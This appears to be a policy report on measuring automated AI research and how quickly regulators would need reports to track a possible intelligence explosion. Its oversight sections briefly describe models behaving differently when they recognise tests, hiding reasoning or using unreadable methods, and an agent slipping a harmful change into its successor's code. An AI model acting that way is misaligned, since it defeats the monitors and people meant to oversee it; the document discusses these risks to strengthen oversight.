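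Amdahl's law is the harshest case, because it assumes that nothing can make up for a slow task. Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats the strength of the bottleneck as something to measure, along with the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them. For example, a company might respond to slow human reviewers by reviewing less, which would bring results sooner but lead to more mistakes.

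Predictions about which tasks will stay with people are mostly guesswork. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, responding to Anthropic's figures in September 2026, expected people to keep the work that is too hard to specify, which falls between the tasks they can write down and hand over. Software companies offer a precedent, since many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship software only moderately faster, with unclear benefit to users. Narayanan thinks AI research will go the same way, and he welcomes the human bottleneck because it keeps people in control.

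Salvaggio describes an experiment on this kind of work. Researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design and run their own experiments and interpret the results, and the papers' authors then graded their work. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at nearly everything else. They didn't take in feedback, and they persisted with approaches that had obviously failed. This is much better evidence about research ability than a benchmark of short tasks, but the finding may not hold for long. Narayanan's own group found similar limits in creativity and judgement, and he leaves them out of his argument because AI companies might soon overcome them.

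The economic model by Davidson and colleagues supports the reply that such tasks might only delay an explosion. In principle, growth can still become explosive if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough. A task that AI can't do limits the loop only until AI learns to do it. Because the limit rises so steeply as AI takes over the last few tasks, research might speed up only a little for years and then a great deal within months. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks AI will take longest to learn or how much they would slow everything else.

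### Processes that take time

A frontier training run can take three months or more, which is a problem for any forecast in which software doubles in quality every few weeks. In the 17-month example, the third doubling already takes less time than that, at 2.6 months. If every doubling needed a new three-month run, progress would level off at one and a half times its starting pace, and all nine doublings would take 29 months.

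Companies have ways around this. One training run can include several doublings' worth of improvements. A company can also improve the same model repeatedly in post-training, or make it cheaper to run, without retraining it from scratch. More efficient training lets a company reach the same level of ability sooner, although it must choose between a quicker run and a better model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far these methods could go.

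Training runs are one case of a more general limit on how much R&D can be done in parallel. Trammell (2026) explains this limit for general readers in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, which draws on a technical paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds. AI research has the same problem for two reasons. First, experiments include computations that must wait for earlier ones, and adding chips allows more experiments at once without making any single experiment faster. Second, researchers have to divide up the work and learn from each other's results, which gets harder when there are a million of them.

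Trammell calls the tools for doing this parallelization technology. One example is software that coordinates a team of AI agents. At any moment, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for using them all at once. If the tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, r > 1 is still enough for an explosion. If they improve more slowly, but faster than AI software in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

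Automated researchers would start with a large advantage over people, because they can share code, experiment logs and everything they know without a training period. Trammell expects this to bring a big one-time jump, after which the pace would depend on how quickly the tools improved, which nobody has measured. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time and seeing when the additional agents start to duplicate each other's work.

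In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) reviews existing experiments with groups of agents and thinks we are already close to the limit of what adding agents can achieve. More agents often solve a problem faster, but they do much less to help the group solve harder problems, and the gains shrink quickly. Interconnects describes the same pattern in AI development, where more agents and more compute bring more repetition. At least one striking result points the other way. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, reportedly came from a very large group of agents, though it isn't clear how many of them were necessary.

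### Forecasts for and against an explosion

Naam argues more broadly that all these diminishing returns add up. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This is much more pessimistic than the rough check by Cunningham and colleagues, which put the loop at about 60% of the necessary strength. Naam relies partly on OpenAI's own data. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, or about 7% more for each doubling of tokens.

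This is serious evidence because it comes from a frontier company's actual research, not from a test. But the number of experiments doesn't directly measure progress. AI may have helped researchers choose better experiments. A shortage of chips may also have limited how many they could run, however capable the AI was, in which case the figures would show a compute bottleneck rather than a weakness in the AI.

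Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also compares extrapolations from benchmarks with the length of tasks that AI completes inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times what OpenAI measured internally and 41 times what Google did. Those gaps are large, but if the length of real-world tasks doubled every 131 days, as METR's benchmark figures have since 2023, real-world tasks would reach the extrapolated lengths in about two years. Naam's more important finding is therefore that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Four months is a short period, and Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

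Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is also sceptical but gives an explosion better odds. In a November 2026 debate, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10–20%. Erdil meant a loop that runs on fixed chips and roughly fixed real-world data and delivers about ten years of progress in six months. Such a loop would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before stalling, and Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to expect that. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the AI 2040 plan, put the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to fully automate their research, quite possibly in 2027, and thinks that weaknesses such as needing so much data would then disappear fairly quickly.

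Both thought the situation called for a serious plan either way. That seems right, since a 10–20% chance of a decade's progress in six months would justify a lot of preparation. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than staff at frontier companies were. The staff know more about current systems, but they may be more inclined to believe in what they are building.

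Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, having previously thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. One reason is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. A bigger reason is how quickly AI has improved at mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI's system solved Navier–Stokes, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours.

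Ord has replied to such enthusiasm that AI can prove theorems but has shown very little ability to ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, while AI companies mainly want methods that work and would gain a lot from a system that tirelessly tried combinations of known ideas. Patel's example is the transformer, which, according to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, people could have invented two years earlier from ideas that already existed.

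Patel is persuasive about AI's ability, but mathematics avoids most of the bottlenecks in AI research. Checking a proof takes little computing power, no training run and no data from the outside world. The 2026 results in mathematics therefore weaken the case that AI will get stuck on intellectually difficult tasks, but they provide almost no evidence about whether 20 million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

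### Bottleneck data that only companies hold

Outsiders are guessing at numbers that the companies could look up. Whitfill and Wu had to take the ratio of research compute to training compute from one press report, but each company's own accounts should show it for every year. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, because those figures are also needed to estimate r.

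Records of experiments would probably be the most useful. A company should be able to list how many it ran, how large they were, and whether results from small models held up in the full-sized run. If small trials have predicted large ones well, and still do as models grow, compute is a weaker bottleneck than the pessimistic estimate of σ implies. Companies also know where people still have to step in, how long training runs take, how much a model improves between runs, and how much of its training data AI systems generated and checked without human help.

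Past records can't fully separate the effects of compute, staff and the use of AI, because all three grew together. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for targeted tests for this reason, and Whitfill and Wu hope to measure σ with randomised trials. A frontier company could give some of its research teams much more AI labour but no extra chips, and compare their progress with the other teams'. Outsiders can't run that trial on unreleased models, and a rule that covered only existing records wouldn't oblige a company to run it.

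## Working out how much warning reports would give

Company records could settle many of these questions, but only if outsiders see them before the situation changes. The speed of that change depends partly on generation time, the time between one AI system and the successor it helps build. Generation time probably has a minimum, which makes the most extreme kind of intelligence explosion unlikely. But progress could still be fast enough to make a report out of date before anyone reads it.

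### Why generation time matters

In the standard growth equation, each software improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next, which is why the 17-month example reaches infinity after about 19 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord instead models progress as a series of trips round the feedback loop, each of which takes time.

If every trip takes six months, a company completes four trips in two years. Each trip adds a finite amount, so capability after two years is finite, however large the gains. The same is true if the trips get shorter but never fall below some minimum, such as a week. Capability could climb extremely steeply, but there would be no date before which it passes every finite level, so its graph would have no vertical asymptote.

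Ord proves that an asymptote requires two things:

- The trips must get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Trips of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to two years. Trips of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually add up to more than any number of years, so they don't shrink fast enough.
- The gains must add up without limit. They can get smaller, but not so quickly that their total stays below a ceiling.

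An asymptote requires both conditions. There is none if the trips shrink too slowly, even if each one multiplies capability by an enormous and growing factor. If the trips shrink fast enough, adding the same small amount of capability each time is enough.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. In it, AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of computers. Each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In practice, each doubling of chip speeds has taken more labour and money than the last, and each new generation of chips takes time to build, however fast the research is.

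Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero. Some feedback loops take decades, such as inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines. Improving pretraining takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but this improves such a small part of AI development that the gains would probably run out soon.

Growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. For example, if capability starts at 2 and each trip adds the square of the current level, capability goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then about 3.3 million. With six-month trips, that takes two years. Capability would reach infinity in finite time if this rule applied continuously, but it never does when each trip takes a fixed time. Ord therefore regards faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote as the default form of explosive growth.

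One path that Ord finds plausible starts with steady exponential progress at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. When generation times reach their minimum, progress settles into a much faster exponential and eventually levels off, perhaps well below the highest possible intelligence.

Institutions could fall behind long before an intelligence explosion. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would take a year. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026) summarises an interview in which Ord says an explosion probably won't happen but still considers a temporary acceleration dangerous. It could leave little chance to learn from weaker systems and turn a one-year lead over a rival into a lead of many years.

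### How training runs affect the time available

The minimum generation time depends heavily on how long it takes to train a new model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow a software-driven explosion. On the median assumptions, software has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. Retraining requires a sixth doubling to halve the length of training runs, so progress takes only about 20% longer to double in speed.

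That calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. If full automation arrives suddenly, while a run still takes 100 days, the delay is much longer. In Forethought's simple simulation, software reaches infinity in about 5 months without retraining, 10 months with 30-day runs and 16 months with 100-day runs. The infinity isn't realistic, but the comparison shows that long training runs give outsiders extra time. Companies could remove much of that time by shortening their runs before they fully automate research.

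The simulation leaves out improvements that don't require a new training run, and these could make an explosion much faster. A regulator should therefore ask how long each kind of training run takes, and treat a sharp drop in any of these times as an early warning. Ord similarly suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the later stage where models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

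### What a late report would miss

In 2026, outside reviews have taken months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anyone relying on that review learned this nearly four months late. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a lighter review based only on the company's report, but it still didn't appear until 20 October.

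New models can easily arrive during such a delay. METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, two months before its verdict on the July models. Similarly, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report in May, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

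The doubling times from the 17-month example can be used to estimate the effect of such delays. The calculation below is an illustration, not a result from Chan and colleagues. As before, it assumes that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. It also assumes that a report reaches its reader four months after the facts it describes.

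At the start, software quality grows about 1.9-fold during those four months. The reader is less than one doubling behind, which is inconvenient but manageable. By the end of the ninth doubling, around month 17, the latest report describes month 13, when only four and a half doublings were complete. Software has since improved about 23-fold. Here is the same calculation for shorter delays:

| Delay | Growth missed at the start | Growth missed around month 17 |
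|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.9-fold | 23-fold |
| Two weeks | 7% | 1.9-fold |
| One day | 0.5% | 5% |

A two-week delay at the end is as bad as a four-month delay at the start. If r were exactly 1, there would always be 1.9-fold growth during the four-month delay, so the case for faster reporting depends on how likely acceleration is.

The gap between reports adds to the delay. If reports are quarterly and each takes four months to arrive, the reader's newest figures are seven months old just before the next report. Around month 17 of the example, software would have improved about 70-fold in those seven months. Continuous access to a company's figures would remove the wait for the next report and the time it takes to write one, but not the time needed for tests. For instance, METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, and late in the example software almost doubles in that time.

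### Noticing the acceleration and acting on it

Suppose a regulator watches for the first doubling that takes less than half the original 4.5 months. In the example, that is the fourth doubling, which takes two months and ends at month 12.5. Even with instant access, the regulator can't confirm how long the doubling took until it ends. Progress reaches ten times its starting pace less than five months later.

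With a four-month reporting delay, the regulator gets the report only about three weeks before the tenfold mark. A two-week delay gives it just over four months. If the regulator then needs three months to decide what to do, its decision comes more than two months after the mark with the four-month delay, about five weeks before it with the two-week delay, and about seven weeks before it with continuous access.

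Real measurements are also noisy, so an acceleration would probably take longer to notice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, a week after its staff finished working at the company, but the faster progress it measured had begun more than a year earlier. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main estimate that benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. Inside access can make reporting much faster, but a short run of data would still make it hard to tell a real acceleration from a few months of unusually good results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the relevant capabilities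 are getting harder to measure.

Even perfect figures couldn't show how far an acceleration would go, because whether growth has an asymptote depends on its whole future path. Ord therefore concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm an explosion or rule one out. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued it would never reach infinity. A regulator who waited for proof would wait too long, so it seems better to act on a combination of weaker signs, such as shorter doubling times and falling generation times.

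The time it takes to act may matter more than the reporting delay. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, which is longer than the 17-month example. They recommend preparing responses in advance and activating them as evidence comes in. They also suggest governments use AI to speed up their own work. If officials have already agreed what to do and who can order it, they might be able to decide in days.

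### How much people can read

Faster reporting also gives people less time to read each report, while automated research produces far more material. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates how much of it people could read. If 10,000 AI agents each produce 1,000 tokens a second, they produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time at 250 words a minute could read roughly 100 million words a day, or about one part in 10,000 of that output. If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, their share would fall to about one part in a million after four years.

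The assumed speed is close to the maximum for current hardware, and agents sometimes sit idle while they wait for results. But Chan and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI alone was 10 trillion tokens a day, so assuming one trillion isn't excessive.

Some kinds of oversight are easier than the comparison suggests. A regulator who wants to know how fast software is improving needs a few reliable numbers, not a trillion tokens. A random sample could also show how often agents make a common mistake, but it is likely to miss rare events. If one agent inserts a single harmful change into the code for its successor, people who read one part in 10,000 at random have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it.

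People may also stop paying attention. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation in which people checked less carefully after the first few results were correct. Frequent false alarms have a similar effect. A thousand readers might therefore notice much less than their reading speed suggests.

### Using AI to read the reports

AI could do most of the reading, checking every experiment, summarising the results and sending anything suspicious to a person. This has already begun. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated monitoring of internal AI use and includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also used free tokens from Anthropic for its own assessment, mostly to analyse data.

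AI readers could keep up with the volume, but someone would have to know that they were reliable. Lermen points out that producing a trustworthy AI overseer is itself a goal of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Automation may speed up alignment research less than capability research, because a program can score a coding task much more easily than it can score honesty. The readers could therefore fall behind the systems they are supposed to check.

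Tests of an AI reader could also mislead, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's probes of Mythos's internal workings, which found signs of such recognition in 29% of test transcripts, though the model mentioned it in only about 1%. Many monitoring systems also rely on reading a model's written reasoning, but models don't always write down the reasoning that matters. Automated researchers looking for efficiency might also adopt methods that use no readable text.

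A regulator could depend less on any one reader by using models from several developers, planting known errors to see whether the models find them, and having people check a random sample of what the models dismiss. An older model might be safer because people have had longer to study it, but it may not understand the work of a much better one. These precautions would make AI-assisted reading useful for finding problems, but a summary that reported no problems still wouldn't prove there were none, particularly if the model that wrote it came from the company under review.

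### How often companies would need to report

A reasonable rule is that a regulator should be able to act before software doubles again. The gap between reports, the delay in delivering them and the time for a decision must then add up to less than one doubling. For the 17-month example, these schedules would meet that rule:

| Stage | Time per doubling | Gap between reports | Delivery delay | Time left to decide |
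|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pace | 4.5 months | One month | Two weeks | Three months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | One week | One week | About a month |
| Ninth doubling | Two weeks | One day | One day | Under two weeks |

Quarterly reports with a one-month delivery delay would arrive in time at the starting pace, but they would leave officials only two weeks to decide. By the ninth doubling, people could follow a few headline figures each day and investigate the most serious warnings, while AI did nearly all the other reading. Officials could realistically decide in under two weeks only if they had chosen the response beforehand.

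If generation times then reached their minimum and progress settled into faster exponential growth, the reporting interval could stop shrinking. It would still have to match the new pace, which might mean continuous access throughout that phase. When progress levelled off, companies could go back to reporting less often. But a few slow weeks wouldn't show that the acceleration was over, so regulators should lengthen the interval more cautiously than they shortened it.

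A fixed reporting interval in law would suit only one of these stages. A better law would tie the interval to the latest measured doubling time and shorten it early if training runs suddenly got shorter. The technical connections and legal permissions for daily access would also have to be in place before they were needed. In the example, the fifth doubling begins after about a year, so a regulator who started preparing on the first day would have that long to move from monthly to weekly reports, and only about four more months to move to daily ones.

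## Choosing measurements that would show the loop closing

Daily reports would achieve little unless their figures changed as the self-improvement loop grew stronger. AI companies already publish many figures about their own research, but these can give very different impressions. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as in 2024, that its researchers thought AI had roughly quadrupled their output, and that its research wasn't yet going twice as fast as it would without AI. All three could be correct because they measure different things, but only the last measures the pace of research.

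A regulator needs figures on inputs (what a company spends on research), automation (how much of the work AI does), speed (how fast AI improves) and oversight (how well people keep track of what AI does). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics across these four areas and recommends using several together because each has serious weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues add a list of data they would like companies to share. The biggest gaps are how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how the companies divide their research spending, and how much AI models contribute to research.

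### Inputs: what the research money buys

Calculating r, the returns to research effort, requires knowing how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this by averaging the growth rates of three inputs: staff, compute for experiments, and AI labour (the compute that runs AI systems as researchers). They weight each input by its share of research spending.

Suppose a company spends 30% of its research budget on staff, 60% on experiments and 10% on AI labour. In a year, its staff doubles, its compute for experiments triples and its AI labour grows tenfold. If we average this growth on a logarithmic scale, weighted by budget share, the company's research effort has tripled. If algorithmic efficiency has also tripled, r is 1, which is the threshold for acceleration. But if AI labour takes 30% of the budget, with 20% for staff and 50% for experiments, the same growth in each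 input means that effort has almost quadrupled, and r is only 0.8, well below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on AI labour's share of spending, and even the better-known figures are unreliable. According to the press report behind Whitfill and Wu's estimates, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. But a later Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. The two estimates probably define research differently, so a reporting rule would have to specify which category each kind of computation belongs in.

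AI labour's share of research spending also affects how much a better AI model speeds up research. In one version of the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the gain from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is that share multiplied by a number they put at 0.15 to 0.3. Their rough threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is a 15% gain per point. On these figures, a company would cross the threshold only if AI labour took at least half of its research spending, and possibly all of it. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, and the 0.15 to 0.3 range comes from old estimates, so a share below half isn't necessarily safe. A quick rise from 5% to 30% would be an important warning.

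Simpler input measures are easier to misread. Compute's share of total research spending should rise as AI replaces staff, but it also rises when a company starts a larger training run or chips become more expensive. Chan, Padarath and colleagues explain that the number of researchers could rise rather than fall until quite late in automation, because people become more valuable while they do the few tasks that AI can't.

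A company could also hide AI labour by recording it as product development or customer service. Requiring the company to report how it uses all its chips, by category, would make this harder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how a partial account can mislead. In August 2026, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Anyone tracking only the best models would have thought that much of the company's experimental research had stopped.

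### Automation: how much of the work AI does

The best-known automation figure is the share of code that AI writes. At Anthropic, AI's share of merged code, meaning code accepted into the company's main codebase, rose from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports the latest figure, from a securities filing.

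That is strong evidence that programming has changed, but the figure will soon be useless as a warning because it can hardly rise further. It also depends on what a company counts. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, has pointed out that including all code for which AI was at all useful gives a much higher share than most people would expect from the phrase "written by AI". Reported AI use among staff also has little room to rise. Chan, Winter and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that "practically all parts of the company" use it.

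Anthropic's estimate of how much research and development work AI leads is more informative, because it covers more than coding and still has plenty of room to rise. It rose from 1% in March to 26% in August 2026. However, Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so outsiders would need to grade a sample of the same work before relying on it.

The share could also rise because AI does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them, and the company would probably never have given anyone that long. In a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, one contributor called the share of work done by AI relatively useless for this reason. That seems too harsh, but companies should also report the share for a fixed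 list of tasks that their researchers did before they had AI agents.

OpenAI published different measures in September 2026. By mid-August, its AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. These figures measure how much AI runs, not what it achieves. Eight hours spent waiting for an experiment or pursuing a dead end might count as a full workday.

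OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities. The list runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing experiments, to communicating the findings. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

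This breakdown is more useful than any total because, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn, automating a final bottleneck could greatly accelerate progress while hardly moving the metrics. For example, going from 98% to 99% automation doubles the maximum speed-up under Amdahl's law but would barely show on a chart of AI's share of the work. A chart of the share people still do would show the change better, because that share would halve.

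Companies could have reasons to distort these figures in either direction. Reporting a high share of AI work helps sell AI products but could also attract regulators. A company that wanted a lower figure could have a person approve each plan that AI wrote and call the work human-led. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest a survey that would help expose this. Whenever a company made a major decision, such as starting a training run, it would record whether AI had proposed the options and whether people had adopted its recommendation without significant changes. They also suggest using software to track how researchers spend their time. If researchers spent most of it checking AI's results, it would be hard to claim that people still did the research.

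### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the real gain.

Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and half on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, and each project needs a fixed amount of both. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole day on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. Kwa argues that, under these assumptions, code output could at most double, however fast coding became. An eightfold increase means that something else has changed, such as how much code each project uses.

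A less strict assumption is that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. In a standard version that weights code and other work equally, the overall gain is the square root of the gain in code, or about 2.8 times. That figure is only an illustration, but Kwa reached a similar conclusion. In all the models in the note, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, provided that each line of code is as good as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

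The condition about quality is hard to accept. *My picture of the present in AI* says that AI-written code is generally sloppier and less reliable, and that often nobody understands it well. Many at Anthropic think Claude's code now matches their own, but that doesn't mean each extra line is as useful. According to the securities filing, engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If the filing used the same measure, the square-root formula would put the gain at about 6.7 times, more than double the previous quarter's. A more likely explanation is that much of the extra code was worth less.

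The speed of research also depends on compute, so even a correct figure for researchers' productivity wouldn't give it. In August 2026, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but less than twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company had said earlier that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Since its staff had reported a fourfold gain, that implies a gain of about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers five times faster would be enough to double progress, and reports a figure of around eight from a model by the AI Futures Project. Because these estimates range from five to forty, a regulator shouldn't try to infer progress from productivity.

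Code volume would also be among the easiest measures to manipulate. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so it has had little reason to inflate the count. If a law attached consequences to the count, a company could lower it by asking its agents for shorter programs, without slowing its research.

### Why staff surveys overstate the gain

Anthropic's fourfold figure came from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. Anthropic asked them how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording sensibly excludes work that only became worth doing because of AI, but staff still had to guess how long their work would have taken without it. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller.

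METR's 2025 trial showed that developers can misjudge whether AI speeds them up. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that AI made the developers 19% slower, although they thought it had made them faster. The trial used early-2025 tools on large, old codebases that the developers knew well, so it isn't evidence that AI slows people down today, but it is a good reason not to treat self-reported gains as measurements.

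METR began another trial to see how the effect was changing, but couldn't finish it. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for a study, and the choice of tasks to include also skewed the results. METR considered the data too compromised to support a reliable figure, though some people reported that the study had found an 18% gain. METR (2026) plans to try shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and to make more use of questionnaires and records of how developers work. Its later survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. That is well below Anthropic's figure but has the same weakness.

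Records of AI agents' work could replace some of the guessing. In a METR (2026) note, a researcher had an AI model read transcripts of coding sessions and estimate how long a person would have taken. On average, its estimates were within a factor of two to three of human ones. There were only 34 samples, and an error of a factor of three is too large to tell a 50% speed-up from a doubling. But the method is easy to repeat, so it might at least show a trend.

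Companies sometimes fall back on surveys when their tests stop working. As METR noted in its review, Anthropic's February 2026 judgement that its models couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the models had already reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work. Sixteen employees are too few to detect a gradual change, and they know which answer would be inconvenient for their employer.

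Surveys would be more useful if an outside body ran them, kept the answers anonymous and asked the same questions at every company. They could also ask about things that aren't in any records. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be rough evidence of whether a shortage of compute would hold back automated research, but they would be easy to collect.

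### Speed: algorithmic efficiency and time horizons

The most direct sign of acceleration is a faster fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If that compute used to halve every eight months and now halves every four, algorithms are improving twice as fast. Companies can calculate this from their own training runs, but outsiders mostly can't, because in 2024 many companies stopped disclosing how much compute they use for pretraining.

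One efficiency figure wouldn't be enough, because training a model to score 50% on a test could get cheaper every year while the best possible score stayed at 75%. The efficiency gain also depends on the size of the training run. In one comparison that Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A company could therefore make its progress look faster or slower by choosing the run size, the test or the models to compare. A regulator should fix several run sizes in advance and use tests that the companies haven't seen.

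Capability scores can show an acceleration but not its cause. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. AI could do very little research on its own then, and the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a new emphasis on reinforcement learning. To conclude that the loop is closing, a regulator would need to see progress speed up more than growth in staff and compute could explain.

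METR's time horizon is probably the most widely cited capability measure. Four of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed named the length of tasks AI can complete as a key measure of progress towards automated research. METR introduced its version in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work, and a model with a 27-hour horizon would still fail about half of the tasks that take people 27 hours.

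Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two years later. METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that a January 2026 update, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, put recent growth at about tenfold a year. Kinniment and colleagues estimated a similar rate in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. By then, public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set with checkable answers.

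Tasks with checkable answers are easier to score but less like research, where often nobody knows what a good result would look like. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic, and Naam's comparison with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures suggests that real work lags far behind. A company could train its models on similar tasks, or give METR a weaker model than the one its own researchers use. The time horizon is still useful as an early warning because it can rise before a company changes how it works, while many of the other metrics show only automation that has already happened.

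The time horizon is getting harder to measure, however. METR's February 2026 progress report says people needed eight hours or less for most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates, so these tasks can't distinguish between models that can do nearly all of them. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Harder tasks cost more to make, because METR has to find out how long they take people. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will go from 27 hours to a full month of work in under ten months. Timing one person on one such task would then take a month, during which the horizon would grow by another fifth.

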